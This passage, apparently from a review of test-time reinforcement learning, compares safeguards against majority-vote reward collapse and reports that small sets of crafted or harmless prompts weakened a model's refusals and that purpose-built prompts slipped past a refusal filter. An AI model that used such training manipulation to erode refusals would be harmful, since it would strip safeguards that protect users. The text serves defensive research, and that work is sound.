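Lin and colleagues based their safeguard, TTRL-Guard, on this warning. It reduces the reward while a problem's majority answer keeps changing, and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates on problems where votes were once split among answers but one now dominates. For Llama-3.2-3B, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Average accuracy over four mathematics tests rose from 24.1% with ordinary TTRL to 29.2%. The gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-7B (42.3% to 45.5%) and Qwen3-4B (57.6% to 59.7%). A competing method did slightly better on Llama.

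Wang and colleagues make updates more cautious on prompts where the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best competing version of TTRL in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and also marking some answers as wrong. These methods deal with close votes, so they offer little protection when a model sides with a pleading user reliably enough that the vote isn't close.

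Correcting a confident mistake requires information from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools, so a popular wrong answer can lose its reward, but no outside checker exists for moral advice. He et al. also favour rewards based on checking solutions, for example by running code. In their experiment, the model checked its own solutions and kept improving without the collapse seen in vote-based training.

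Limiting the number of training problems also helps. He et al. found that training on a small set avoided general collapse, even when the model's initial answers were all wrong. The changes stayed mostly local. But the 50 harmless prompts that weakened refusals were also a small set, so a small training set doesn't guarantee that a model's values won't change.

The most direct safeguard for refusals is to exclude them from the vote. Khattar and colleagues gave no reward when the majority label wasn't a number, so that the model could learn only from mathematics problems. With this filter, mixing in ordinary jailbreak prompts neither shifted Qwen-0.5B towards refusal nor reduced its mathematical accuracy, but the purpose-built prompts got past the filter. A developer who uses TTRL anyway can test the model on a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests after every few updates, and restore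 saved weights if its refusals start to change.
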